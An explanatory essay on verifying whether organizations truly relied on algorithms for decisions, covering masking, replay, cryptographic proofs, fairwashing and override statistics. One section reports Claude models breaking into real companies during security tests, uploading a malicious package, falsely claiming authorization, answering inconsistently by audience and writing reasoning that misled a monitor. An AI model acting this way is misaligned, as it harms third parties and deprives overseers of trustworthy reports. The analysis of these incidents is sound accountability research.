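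On March 31, 2020, Hellerstein issued a preliminary order barring the office from applying stricter release standards than it had used before June 6, 2017. He found that the detainees would probably prove the policy existed. The NYCLU returned to court that December to enforce the order. In March 2025, lawyers for the detainees said the practice was back. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025) gives their figures for January 2024 to February 2025 as one release, no bonds and a detention rate of 99.8%. President Biden was in office for most of that period, so the change of president in 2025 can't account for these figures.

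### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine, which runs Stanford University's hospitals, chose seven of its more than 1,300 residents to receive some of its first 5,000 doses of a Covid vaccine (Michigan Public, 2020). Residents are doctors in training who often treat Covid patients, but higher-ranking doctors with less exposure to patients got priority over them. One resident complained to ProPublica that residents had to put breathing tubes into patients while some senior doctors joined by video (*Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents*, Route Fifty, 2020).

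About 100 residents and fellows protested on December 18. Tim Morrison, a manager, told them, "Our algorithm…clearly didn't work", according to BigDATAwire (2020), and one protester shouted back that algorithms "suck".

The algorithm was a short formula that people had written. MIT Technology Review obtained a diagram of it. Staff got points for age, with extra points for those over 65 or under 25, and points for how common Covid was among people in the same job or department. The formula also took account of state health guidelines, but it gave no points for treating Covid patients. Most residents are in their late twenties or thirties, so they earned little for age, and Stanford had told them that they also lost out because they had no assigned location to enter into the calculation. Karen Hao, who reported on the formula, says in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have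 a weakness* that it was not very complex and that researchers disagreed about whether to call it an algorithm at all. An analysis published by PBS concluded that the fault lay in the instructions, since the software had followed them.

Nothing suggests that anyone at Stanford set out to exclude residents. The result embarrassed the hospital, which promised a new plan on the day of the protest. This looks like a design error. Someone who didn't understand the formula could have caught it by counting the residents on the list.

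"The algorithm didn't work" was also an excuse, though a brief one. That same day Stanford took "complete responsibility for the errors in the execution of our vaccine distribution plan", in a statement quoted by Palo Alto Online (2020). But Stanford seems to have executed the formula faithfully, and the error was in the formula itself. More seriously, the chief residents wrote that, as they understood it, leaders had noticed the error on Tuesday and released the list on Thursday anyway. SorryWatch, a website that critiques apologies, notes that the hospital admitted it had at first brushed off the flaws. If the chief residents were right, the list had become the leaders' own decision by the time they released it.

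### Records that separate masking from honest tuning

Every organization that uses a scoring tool has to adjust it sometimes. To tell whether an adjustment was honest, an investigator would want to know what the people who made it had already seen and what they were trying to achieve.

A dated version history helps with the first question. If the 400-person firm fixed its formula in March and first scored its staff in April, the directors could hardly have tailored the weights to a list of names, though they could still have guessed how particular people would score. If they changed the weights between two runs in April, they need a good explanation. Dates can mislead without the messages sent around the same time. Evans and Koulish counted 19 versions of the immigration tool, including new ones on January 11, 12 and 13, 2014. An email had announced the scoring changes on January 6, so the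 three versions were more likely a planned update that took several days to install than an attempt to get a particular result.

Messages explaining a change can show its purpose, and the one from ICE headquarters is unusually frank. The Social Security Administration also explained its purpose when it changed the mandatory software that its examiners use for disability claims. It said in an official message that the new version would stop examiners from mistakenly using a particular rule to decide a claim. Talbert objects that the agency changed how a regulation worked in practice without amending it. That may be a fair criticism, but the agency recorded the change and gave a reason that others could check. An organization that was masking would be more likely to record a vague reason, or none.

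Tests run before adoption are harder to fake after the fact. Someone tuning a tool honestly would try the new settings on old cases and compare the results with what happened later. For the immigration tool, that would mean checking how many people rated low-risk had missed hearings or committed crimes. Directors who are masking would have little use for such a test, since they need to know whether the names they want are on the list. Their comments on a trial run might therefore be about particular people ("why is she still on here?") rather than errors.

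The firm should also be able to say what it tried and rejected. Suppose it tested six formulas and kept the only one that led to the dismissal of all the staff who had complained about overtime. The chosen formula might look sensible on its own, and the five rejected ones would be the best evidence against it. Honest teams discard formulas too, but they can usually give reasons that don't depend on who ranked lowest.

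Vendor contracts can put part of the evidence outside the organization's control. A contract may specify who can change the settings, whether the vendor must approve or log a change, and what each change costs. The Houston school district, for example, would have had to pay to rerun its analysis of teachers, so a rerun should have produced an invoice. A dismissed employee's lawyer could compare the firm's account with the vendor's support tickets, which the firm's directors can't edit. However, the vendor isn't neutral, because it wants to keep its customer, and it may call the settings a trade secret or have deleted the old ones.

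An organization's failure to produce a record doesn't prove that the record doesn't exist. When Evans, Koulish and their colleagues first asked for the immigration tool's scoring rules, the government replied that it had no such records, but it released more than 1,700 pages after a lawsuit and a settlement. Its failure to produce any validation data is stronger evidence because it came after the lawsuit, but it still doesn't prove that nobody ever ran a test.

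### If every threshold is a human choice

Someone could object that all automation is masking, because people choose every target, weight and cutoff. Cofone's point about accuracy seems to support this. If there is no neutral output to predict, investigators have no unadjusted version of a tool to compare with the one they suspect.

But masking depends on people choosing the result, not just a setting. Directors who decide to dismiss the forty lowest scorers have chosen a number and a standard, but not Asha in particular. One test is whether they would have kept the same settings if other people had scored lowest. Evans and Koulish likewise accept that adapting an algorithm is not wrong in itself. They object to ICE's changes because the tool's output was still called "risk" after the tool had largely stopped measuring it.

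The Stanford case shows that this test is incomplete. Stanford's leaders saw who was on the list, wanted different people on it, and changed their plan. They said openly what they were doing and why, so this wasn't masking. Masking also requires people to present the output as something it isn't, such as an independent measurement. An agency that announced "we detain everyone who arrived after January 1, 2014" might be acting unlawfully, but it would not be presenting its decision as the result of a score.

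By this standard, ICE's removal of the release option in 2017 is a strong case of masking. After the change, even the lowest score could not produce a recommendation to release, yet the program was still called a risk assessment. The 2014 changes are a less clear case, because headquarters told its own staff that it was fitting the tool to their decisions, and it moved some scores in detainees' favor. The detainees and the immigration judges who reviewed their cases had the most reason to object, but they did not normally see the tool's results.

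Talbert argues that government agencies, whatever their motive, may need to give public notice before changing a mandatory system if the design rules out lawful lines of reasoning and also shapes the record that courts see. He would exempt minor adjustments, including changes to thresholds, that don't materially affect outcomes. That condition matters because in 2014 a one-point change to a threshold, combined with a two-point change to an offense's score, ended release recommendations for a whole group. Agencies would have to measure the effect of a change before calling it minor. The test would not show whether anyone had lied, and it would not apply to private employers.

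Cases are difficult when a person has two motives for the same setting. A director who believes that attendance matters, and who also dislikes Asha, might raise the weight given to attendance knowing that she is often absent. The version history would show only that the weight went up. Investigators would learn more by checking whether the director had argued for the change before anyone planned the layoffs, and whether the new weight stayed in place after Asha left.

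## Re-running the decision: logs, replay and cryptographic proof

A version history lists a tool's settings over time, but it doesn't show whether anyone used the tool for the decision in dispute. For that, an investigator needs the decision record, which contains the inputs, system version, settings, output and any human action for that case. Some laws require organizations to keep such records, and engineers often save much of the same information to find bugs.

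### Five tests of a claimed decision

An investigator checking the 400-person firm's dismissal letter could ask five questions.

1. Did the system exist, and did it run, when the firm says it did? Invoices, server logs and the vendor's usage records should agree. If the firm bought the software in June and dismissed people in May, the letter is false.
2. Is there an output for this person? If the software scored 391 people and Asha isn't among them, it didn't select her. A missing file proves less than a missing name, because the firm may have deleted the file for an innocent reason.
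3. Does replay, meaning running the recorded inputs through the recorded system again, give the same output? With a fixed formula, a different result proves that the record is wrong or incomplete somewhere. It doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive.
4. Did the output come before the decision? If a director emailed the forty names on Monday and the software first ran on Thursday, the scores weren't the reason.
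5. Does the firm's action match the output? If the cutoff was 60 and Asha lost her job with a score of 62, somebody departed from the system's recommendation, and the letter is false for her.

These tests would expose a list that managers wrote by hand and the nine favorites whom the directors swapped out, but they can miss masking. If the directors reran the software until they liked the names and kept only the last run, that run would have an output for everyone, replay perfectly and predate the letters, and the firm would have followed it. The investigator therefore has to ask for every run.

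When a firm claims the opposite, that its managers made the choice, passing all five tests counts against it.

The tests also depend on the logs being genuine. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR found spoofing in 7% of the transcripts it examined after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Copies outside the suspect's control, such as a vendor's own logs, are therefore stronger evidence.

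### Sealing the rule in advance

An organization can create better evidence before any dispute begins. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, observe that publishing a rule doesn't reassure the people it affects, who can still wonder whether "some bureaucrat singled me out on a whim". They want organizations to prove what they call procedural regularity: that they applied one announced rule to everyone, and fixed it before they knew whom it would affect. Their scheme works roughly like this:

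1. The organization writes down its rule, adds a long random number and computes a hash of the two together. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, and changing a single digit of the file gives a completely different string. The random number stops outsiders from guessing likely rules and hashing each one.
2. It publishes the hash or sends it to a regulator. Kroll and colleagues compare this to a sealed envelope, since nobody can read the rule from the hash and the organization can't change the rule without breaking the match.
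3. It seals each person's inputs the same way. With each decision it issues a zero-knowledge proof, a file that lets anyone check that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed inputs, gives this outcome. The proof reveals neither the rule nor the inputs.
4. If a court later orders the organization to disclose the rule, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published string.

The proofs for a real system are too long to do by hand, but a simpler kind of seal, called a Pedersen commitment, shows how they can work. The firm's weights for sales, manager's rating and attendance are 5, 3 and 2 tenths. In March it picks the secret random numbers 4, 6 and 1 and publishes three results. Each is the remainder after dividing by 23:

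2⁵ × 3⁴ → 16

2³ × 3⁶ → 13

2² × 3¹ → 12

Seeing the 16 doesn't help anyone find the 5, because any other weight would also give 16 with a suitable random number.

In April the firm tells Asha that her score is 62. Her record is 60, 80 and 40, or 6, 8 and 4 in tens. The firm also gives her one number that combines its random numbers with her record:

4 × 6 + 6 × 8 + 1 × 4 = 76

Asha raises each published number to the power of her own figure and multiplies the results. Then she does the same sum with the score the firm claims:

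16⁶ × 13⁸ × 12⁴ → 12

2⁶² × 3⁷⁶ → 12

The two lines match because raising a sealed weight to the power of her figure multiplies the weight by that figure in the exponent, and multiplying the results adds those products together, which is how the firm calculates the score. She has therefore checked her score without learning the weights. If the firm had swapped the weights on sales and attendance after March and told her the score was 56, the second line would have come to 16 and the two would not have matched.

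With numbers this small, the firm could cheat by replacing 76 with 8, which would make the false score pass. Real systems use numbers so large that no computer could find such a substitute. Three employees who pooled their records and scores could also work out the weights. A full zero-knowledge proof prevents this by proving only that a score fell below the sealed cutoff.

The proof doesn't show that the inputs are right. If Asha's attendance was really 80 and an import error had halved it, her calculation would still match. Kroll and colleagues also warn that proving software meets its specification doesn't prove the specification is lawful or wise. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) argues against them that bias often comes from wider social processes, so technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes. That is a valid limit on what the scheme can do about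 discrimination, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the software really chose them.

The directors could cheat more directly by sealing six different rules in March and opening whichever one produced the names they wanted. To prevent this, the firm would have to enter its rule in a public register that shows how many rules it has sealed and stops anyone from adding entries with false dates. Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, design record-keeping of that kind for governments that access encrypted data under secret rules.

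### What proofs cost in 2026

A proof has to cover every step of a calculation, so a formula with three weights would take almost no computing to prove. Language models would take far more, because they perform billions of steps for each word. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report that proving a calculation typically adds at least 1,000 times the work of the original. They cite a system that took around 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with up to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

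Cryptographic proofs are slow to generate on ordinary processors, even for very small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured an average of 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model, reading 16 tokens (words or word fragments). The largest version it tested took 526 seconds. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which aims to prove how a developer trained a model, was much faster with 512 tokens. Its proving time rose from 15.7 seconds to 130.6 seconds as the models grew about a hundredfold, to 13 billion parameters. *NanoZK* (2026) gives each layer of a model its own small proof, so many computers can work on the proofs at once.

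The computation needed to prove a model's output fell sharply in November. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times. (MoE, or "mixture of experts", models use only part of their network for each word.) If the model needed ten minutes to read the firm's 400 appraisals, proving the run would take about 12 to 16 hours on the same hardware. That would be practical for one round of layoffs, but not for every reply from a chatbot.

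Checks that take less computation give weaker guarantees. In Anchuri and colleagues' method, the provider seals all the values that the model calculated to reach its answer. The checker picks one value in the output at random and follows a random path back to the input, redoing the arithmetic at each step. A substituted model would almost certainly fail at one of the steps. This check takes milliseconds, but its formal guarantee only covers models that behave substantially differently from the promised one, and it reveals some of the model's internal values. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) have the provider save small fingerprints during the calculation, which someone else can check later with much less computation than the original run. In their tests, this caught every changed model, prompt or level of numerical precision, with no false alarms.

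Another option is hardware attestation, in which the chip certifies the software it is running. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that this is available now but doesn't protect against sophisticated physical attacks on the widely used H100 chip.

All these methods establish which model produced a text. With FlashProve, the firm could prove that a particular model, given a particular prompt, named Asha, but she still wouldn't know how many other prompts the directors had tried.

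### Explanations built to mislead

An organization can keep an accurate record and still publish a misleading account of it. Aïvodji and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that a computer can generate such accounts systematically. They started with complex models, trained on real income and criminal-record data, that treated groups unequally. They then searched for a short list of if-then rules that agreed with the complex model on most people but looked considerably fairer. An organization could publish the list as an explanation of its model.

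Suppose 36 of the 40 people the firm dismissed had missed both annual targets, and nobody else at the firm had. The other four had met their targets but taken long medical leave. The directors announce that the software dismissed people who missed both targets. That explanation fits the outcomes of 396 of the 400 staff, or 99%, but it leaves out the only four dismissals likely to be illegal.

Checking the explanation separately for each group exposes the concealment. If ten people took long leave, the rule is right for only six of them but for all 390 others. Shamsabadi and colleagues (2022) built a detector on this principle in *Washing The Unwashable*. They found that the gap in accuracy between groups was significantly larger for deliberately misleading explanations than for honest ones, and that the detector still worked against an opponent who knew its method.

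LIME and SHAP, two of the most popular tools for explaining individual decisions, can be fooled. They make many altered copies of a person's record, feed them to the model and check which alterations change the result. Many of the copies combine facts that no real person would have. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that recognized such copies and applied a harmless rule to them, while deciding real cases by race. The tools often reported the harmless rule, and LIME was easier to fool than SHAP.

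Anchuri and colleagues use "fairwashing" for a cruder trick, in which a provider gives its users a biased model and gives the auditor an unbiased one. Volkswagen did something similar when it designed engine software to defeat emissions tests. A commitment helps because the provider would have to prove that both models match it. Researchers at a 2026 verification workshop gave this use a lot of attention, and *AViD Workshop 2026* describes proving which version of a model is running as both commercially useful and technically feasible with current methods. But an auditor would still need to examine the committed model on real cases, because a model like Slack and colleagues' would pass the version check.

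### Replaying a language model

Replay is harder when the firm used a language model. Someone may have typed the prompt into a chatbot on a personal account and never saved it. Developers also withdraw old models. Fox's question to ChatGPT about the humanities grants survived, but anyone who enters it today will get an answer from a later model.

The same model can also answer the same prompt differently, even when it is set to always pick the likeliest next word, which should remove chance. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with that setting and got 80 different answers. The company traced this to the way servers process many users' requests together. The size of the group changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding, and a tiny difference can change which word the model picks. The company's fix made all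 1,000 answers identical but slowed the server by about a fifth. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has since reported that its own version of the fix slows the server very little.

An agent that works for hours makes thousands of choices, and a replay may not reproduce them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found that its Claude models had broken into real organizations' computers during security tests, and it replayed parts of the recorded runs. In one run, an unreleased research model had recognized that its target was a real company and stopped attacking it. Anthropic restarted the model from that moment many times, for up to ten further actions each time. The model backed off in only 5.5% of the replays, even though the record of the original run was accurate.

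With a language model, a single replay that doesn't match therefore proves little. An investigator should run a hundred replays and see how often the recorded output appears. If Asha is on the list in 10 of them, her being on the firm's list isn't suspicious. But suppose the firm's list included five people who had complained about unpaid overtime, and each appears in about 10% of the replays, independently of the others. The chance of all five being on one list is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. That would suggest that the directors had kept rerunning the model, or had used a different prompt from the one they disclosed. The investigator could check whether their appearances are independent by counting how often the five appear together in the replays.

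Kroll and colleagues discuss a similar problem in the State Department's visa lottery. Publishing a lottery's code doesn't prove that the draw was fair, because nobody can repeat the draw. They propose that any random input should come from a source that no interested party controls, and that the organization should be able to reproduce the result. For a language model, an outsider could draw the seed, the number that starts off its random choices. If the seed were fixed and the rounding problem solved, the directors could run the model twenty times and get the same forty names each time.

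### Asking the model why

If replay is difficult, an investigator may be tempted to ask the model to explain its output. Reasoning models also generate written reasoning before they answer, which the firm may have saved.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models' written reasoning by slipping hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers knew part of the real reason for that answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. These models are now old, but Anthropic still warned in its September 2026 assessment that models don't always write down everything they are thinking.

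Answers to later questions are even less reliable because they depend on how the question is worded, so a lawyer could get a different answer on the record by changing the question. In one of the break-ins, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched its fictional target's. Anthropic paused the recorded run at various points and asked whether the model was authorized to access the system. It said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model admitted every time that it had no authorization.

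Claude Mythos 5, the model in another break-in, also changed its answers depending on who would read them. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't see. Some of its answers contradicted each other, so they can't all have been honest.

Written reasoning can mislead even a reviewer who has the rest of the record. Anthropic uses an AI monitor to look for dangerous behavior in transcripts. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions in Mythos 5's run when it read the reasoning too, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. An investigator looking into the firm's layoffs might do well to read what the model did before reading its explanation.

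Anthropic says that in practice it trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Reasoning that a model wrote while it was working is still a useful lead, especially when it includes something awkward. But if the personnel director asks a model in July why it chose Asha in April, the reply is newly written text and only weak evidence of the model's reasons in April.

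### Dividing the blame for a break-in

Anthropic's records were detailed enough to divide the blame for the break-ins between the models and the people who ran the tests. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) attributed this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the exercises.

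The July report called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that runs a model in a test. Its main evidence was that the models had mostly written that they were in a simulation. On September 9 Anthropic revised this view, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It now found the models' behavior misaligned because they had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing and had pursued their task recklessly.

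The case for blaming people is strong. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. The prompts put no limits on where the models could look. Neither company had checked every route to the internet beforehand or monitored the logs during the tests, and the earliest break-in, in January, went unnoticed until August. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command for giving up failed because of another misconfiguration, and the model tried seven more times before its run ended.

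To test the effect of a working exit, Anthropic also replayed the research model's run from the point where its assigned target shut down, this time with instructions that let it end an impossible task without penalty. The model gave up within four turns in every replay.

To find the models' share of the blame, Anthropic edited the records and replayed them. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. Just before the model committed to this plan, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. A line explicitly saying that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by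 its original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative. So its stated belief that everything was simulated doesn't explain its behavior very well.

Opus 4.7's behavior changed more when it was told that access was not permitted than when it was given evidence that the company was real. It acted against the real company in about 69% of the unaltered replays, and in about 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the company had existed for years. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, mostly harmless browsing, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The prompt and the model therefore share the blame fairly evenly. A clearer prompt would have prevented the attack, but the model also did not check something that it could judge correctly when somebody else raised it.

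Anthropic then put other models in the same position, which amounts to a comparator test. Given Mythos 5's record up to the moment of decision, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 declined to take the next step in every replay, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23%. All of them had the same open connection, so the choice of model made a large difference. But Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 and chosen to test it, so blaming the model moves responsibility from one group of Anthropic's staff to another.

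Anthropic ran all these experiments on its own models and used AI graders to sort most of the results. The replays began partway through recorded runs, and another Claude model invented some of the computers' responses, so they can't reproduce exactly what happened. The September findings are more believable than July's because they are worse for the product Anthropic sells. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, and it has given METR access to its staff and to a much wider set of records for an independent investigation.

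## Statistical patterns in scores, overrides and review times

Replaying a decision requires the original system or good records of it, and a dismissed employee may get neither. Firms often hand over no more than a spreadsheet of names, scores and outcomes. That can be enough to show that people departed from the software's output, and sometimes suggests why.

### Twelve swaps at the 400-person firm

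Suppose that 30 of the firm's 400 staff had signed a complaint about unpaid overtime. The letter says that the software picked the 40 lowest scorers, but the spreadsheet looks like this:

| | Signed the complaint | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| 40 lowest scorers: dismissed | 3 | 25 |
| 40 lowest scorers: kept | 0 | 12 |
| 360 higher scorers: dismissed | 11 | 1 |
| 360 higher scorers: kept | 16 | 332 |

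The letter is false for 12 of the people who received it, since they weren't among the 40 lowest scorers. Statistics can help investigate why the directors picked those 12, 11 of whom had signed the complaint.

Imagine that the directors had drawn the 12 names blindly from the 360 higher scorers, 27 of whom had signed. On average they would have drawn about one signer:

12 × 27/360 = 0.9

The chance of drawing 11 or more comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which involves nothing harder than counting the possible draws. There are about 8.2 × 10²¹ ways to choose 12 people from 360. A draw with exactly 11 signers combines 11 of the 27 signers (13,037,895 ways) with one of the 333 others:

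13,037,895 × 333 ≈ 4.34 billion

Another 17,383,860 draws consist entirely of signers, which brings the total to about 4.36 billion. Dividing by the number of possible draws gives the probability:

4.36 × 10⁹ ÷ 8.2 × 10²¹ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹³

That is about 5 in 10 trillion, which is the chance of seeing this pattern if the directors had picked names blindly, as no firm does. It is not the chance that the directors are innocent. The calculation shows that they picked people by something connected with signing, but not what that was.

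The firm might answer that it was cutting back the night shift, where most of the complaint's signers happened to work. Say that 20 of the higher scorers worked nights, 15 of them signers, and the directors took 12 people from that group. Chance would now predict 9 signers, and the probability of 11 or more is

(1,365 × 5 + 455) ÷ 125,970 ≈ 0.06

Changing the pool makes the same dismissals mildly unusual instead of practically impossible. Most of the argument in a real case would be about the pool. The signers' lawyers would want to know when the firm decided to cut the night shift, and whether anyone had proposed it before the complaint. Even if the firm had a good answer, its letter would still be false, because it blamed the software for the firm's decision about shifts.

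The directors spared 12 low scorers, none of whom had signed, but this is weak evidence of bias. Only three signers were among the 40 lowest scorers, and a blind choice of 12 would have missed all three about a third of the time. Three is also the number that chance predicts for the bottom 40 (40 × 30/400), so there is no sign that the scores were biased against signers; the bias came from the swaps. If the directors had instead hidden their choice by adjusting the formula, there might be no swaps, and the signers would be concentrated at the bottom of the ranking. That pattern is harder to interpret, because the firm could say that weak performers are the ones who complain.

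A lawyer who checks enough traits will also find a pattern by chance. On average, one in 20 unrelated traits will show a pattern that has a 1-in-20 chance of arising by coincidence. This is a serious problem for borderline results but not for this one. Even if the lawyer had checked a million traits, the chance of finding a pattern this strong would be only 1 in 2 million.

Small numbers are a more common obstacle. If the directors had swapped in one person, and that person had signed, the probability would be 27/360, or 7.5%. If they had swapped in three people and two had signed, it would be about 1.6%. A director can punish one employee without leaving a statistical trace, so that employee needs other evidence, such as a comparable colleague with a lower score who kept their job.

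### Changes over time

Patterns over time can help separate the managers' part from the software's. Suppose managers in a firm's Leeds office override the software's recommendations 10% of the time for two years, then 40% of the time after a new director arrives in January. If the version history shows no update that month, the director is the more likely cause. If the vendor also installed an update in January, the investigator needs another office for comparison. Suppose York got the same update but kept its director, and its rate rose from 10% to 15%. The update then probably accounts for about 5 points of the 30-point rise in Leeds, and the new director is the obvious explanation for the other 25, unless something else happened in Leeds.

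Dates on individual scores matter too, because a manager's rating entered after the dismissal list went to payroll can't have put anyone on it. One late entry could be a manager catching up on paperwork. But if 10% of staff were dismissed, only about two of 20 late ratings would belong to them by chance. If 14 did, somebody was probably filling in scores to fit the list. Scores clustered at 58 and 59 when the cutoff is 60 are another warning sign, since a person working backward from the desired result has no reason to go much lower.

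### How officials override risk scores

Researchers have looked for such patterns mainly in courts, where judges see a defendant's risk score and may ignore it. Their results suggest caution in interpreting differences between groups. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, and that the tool did not increase releases overall. But the research that Narayanan quotes attributes the gap to differences between rural and city judges.

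Either account could produce the same statewide figures. Suppose that rural judges follow 80% of lenient recommendations and city judges 50%, and that none of them pays any attention to race. If 80% of white defendants and 20% of Black defendants appear before rural judges, the statewide rates will be

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% for white defendants

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50% = 56% for Black defendants

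Telling the two accounts apart requires comparing defendants who appeared before the same judge. Similarly, if one department head at the 400-person firm made all 12 swaps, and that department contained most of the signers, the signers should be compared with the other people in that department.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarizes Stevenson and Doleac's study of how judges used the risk scores that Virginia introduced for felony sentencing. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient with young defendants who had high scores, and they used the scores less over time. *Ghosting the Machine* adds that judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, and that young people would have served longer if judges had followed the tool. An investigator who found only that overrides followed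 a pattern could not tell whether judges acted out of mercy or prejudice.

Staff don't always override automated recommendations selectively. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a tool that helps staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. Staff followed its recommendations about equally for Black and white children, and after the tool was introduced, the investigation rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children.

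Overrides can also be better informed than the score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of such studies, describes a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm. A model with additional information about each case predicted these judges' decisions better, but it predicted the weaker judges' decisions worse. This suggests a test for the firm's swaps. If the directors knew something relevant that the software didn't, such as who was about to lose a professional license, that fact should predict who was swapped in, at least roughly. If signing the complaint is the only predictor in the personnel files, it is harder to believe that the directors acted on such knowledge. The finding is tentative because the study had only 62 judges, and in a laboratory study also covered by the review, people who saw an algorithm's advice still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone.

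The review also reports that judges who received recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment, a score for defendants awaiting trial, made decisions that matched them 70% of the time. But *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports a randomized trial of the same tool, in which giving judges the score made little overall difference to their decisions. Judges and the tool often agree because both rely on the same facts. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show whether people are following the software, so it can't test an organization's claim that they aren't.

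### When the organization says that people decided

Some organizations instead want to show that a person made the decision, and they usually have a record of someone approving it. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, points out that the approval is recorded as a human decision but that the record doesn't show whether approving was the only practical option. To find out, an investigator has to look at how long reviewers took, how often they disagreed with the system, and what happened when they did.

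The best-known figure of this kind concerns the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a news service, reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to

300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 100 hours

or two and a half working weeks for one doctor. An average like this doesn't mean that a doctor opened a file every 1.2 seconds. Someone who signed off claims in batches of 50 and spent a minute on each batch would produce the same number. But no doctor could have read the patients' records at that speed, so if the figure is right, the review of individual claims was nominal.

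Cigna's PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") process flags claims in which Cigna doesn't accept the patient's diagnosis as a reason for the procedure. Patients in California sued in July 2023, and their summary in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) alleges that reviewers used PxDx to deny thousands of claims at once "without meaningful medical review". In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". That denial doesn't settle much, because a simple lookup table can decide a claim as completely as a complicated model can if the doctor who signs looks at nothing else.

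InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Judge Dale Drozd accepted Cigna's argument that three of the patients had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. Like the dismissed employees, patients can't easily tell from a denial which process produced it. According to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026), a fourth plaintiff withdrew on August 12, 2026, leaving two.

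No court has yet decided whether Cigna's doctors reviewed the claims. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on August 24, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and its last corporate witness was due to testify in mid-October. The patients proposed to ask on October 29 for permission to sue on behalf of a larger group. Motions would continue into May 2027. A second suit over PxDx, in Connecticut, involves the same witnesses.

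### UnitedHealth and the missing comparison

In 2023, the families of two people who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, over nH Predict, software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. Both of the deceased had belonged to UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, private alternatives to the public insurance for older Americans. The Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* describes the allegation that the tool overrode physicians' decisions.

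In the surviving claims, families allege that software made coverage decisions that UnitedHealth's plan documents said "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make. UnitedHealth replies that this rests on a "faulty premise" because nH Predict is not used to make coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated March 9, left that question for later but ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about whether the tool was designed to replace physicians' judgment, how the company evaluated and paid the staff who recommended coverage, and how its internal AI board oversaw the tool. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code, data or rules.

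The order also cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which reported that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using nH Predict and naviHealth, the subsidiary behind the tool, in 2019. The court treated changes in practice since 2017 as possible circumstantial evidence and rejected the company's attempt to exclude earlier records. But the doubling can't isolate the software's effect, because UnitedHealth began using the subsidiary and its tool together. New managers with a strict policy could have doubled denials without the software.

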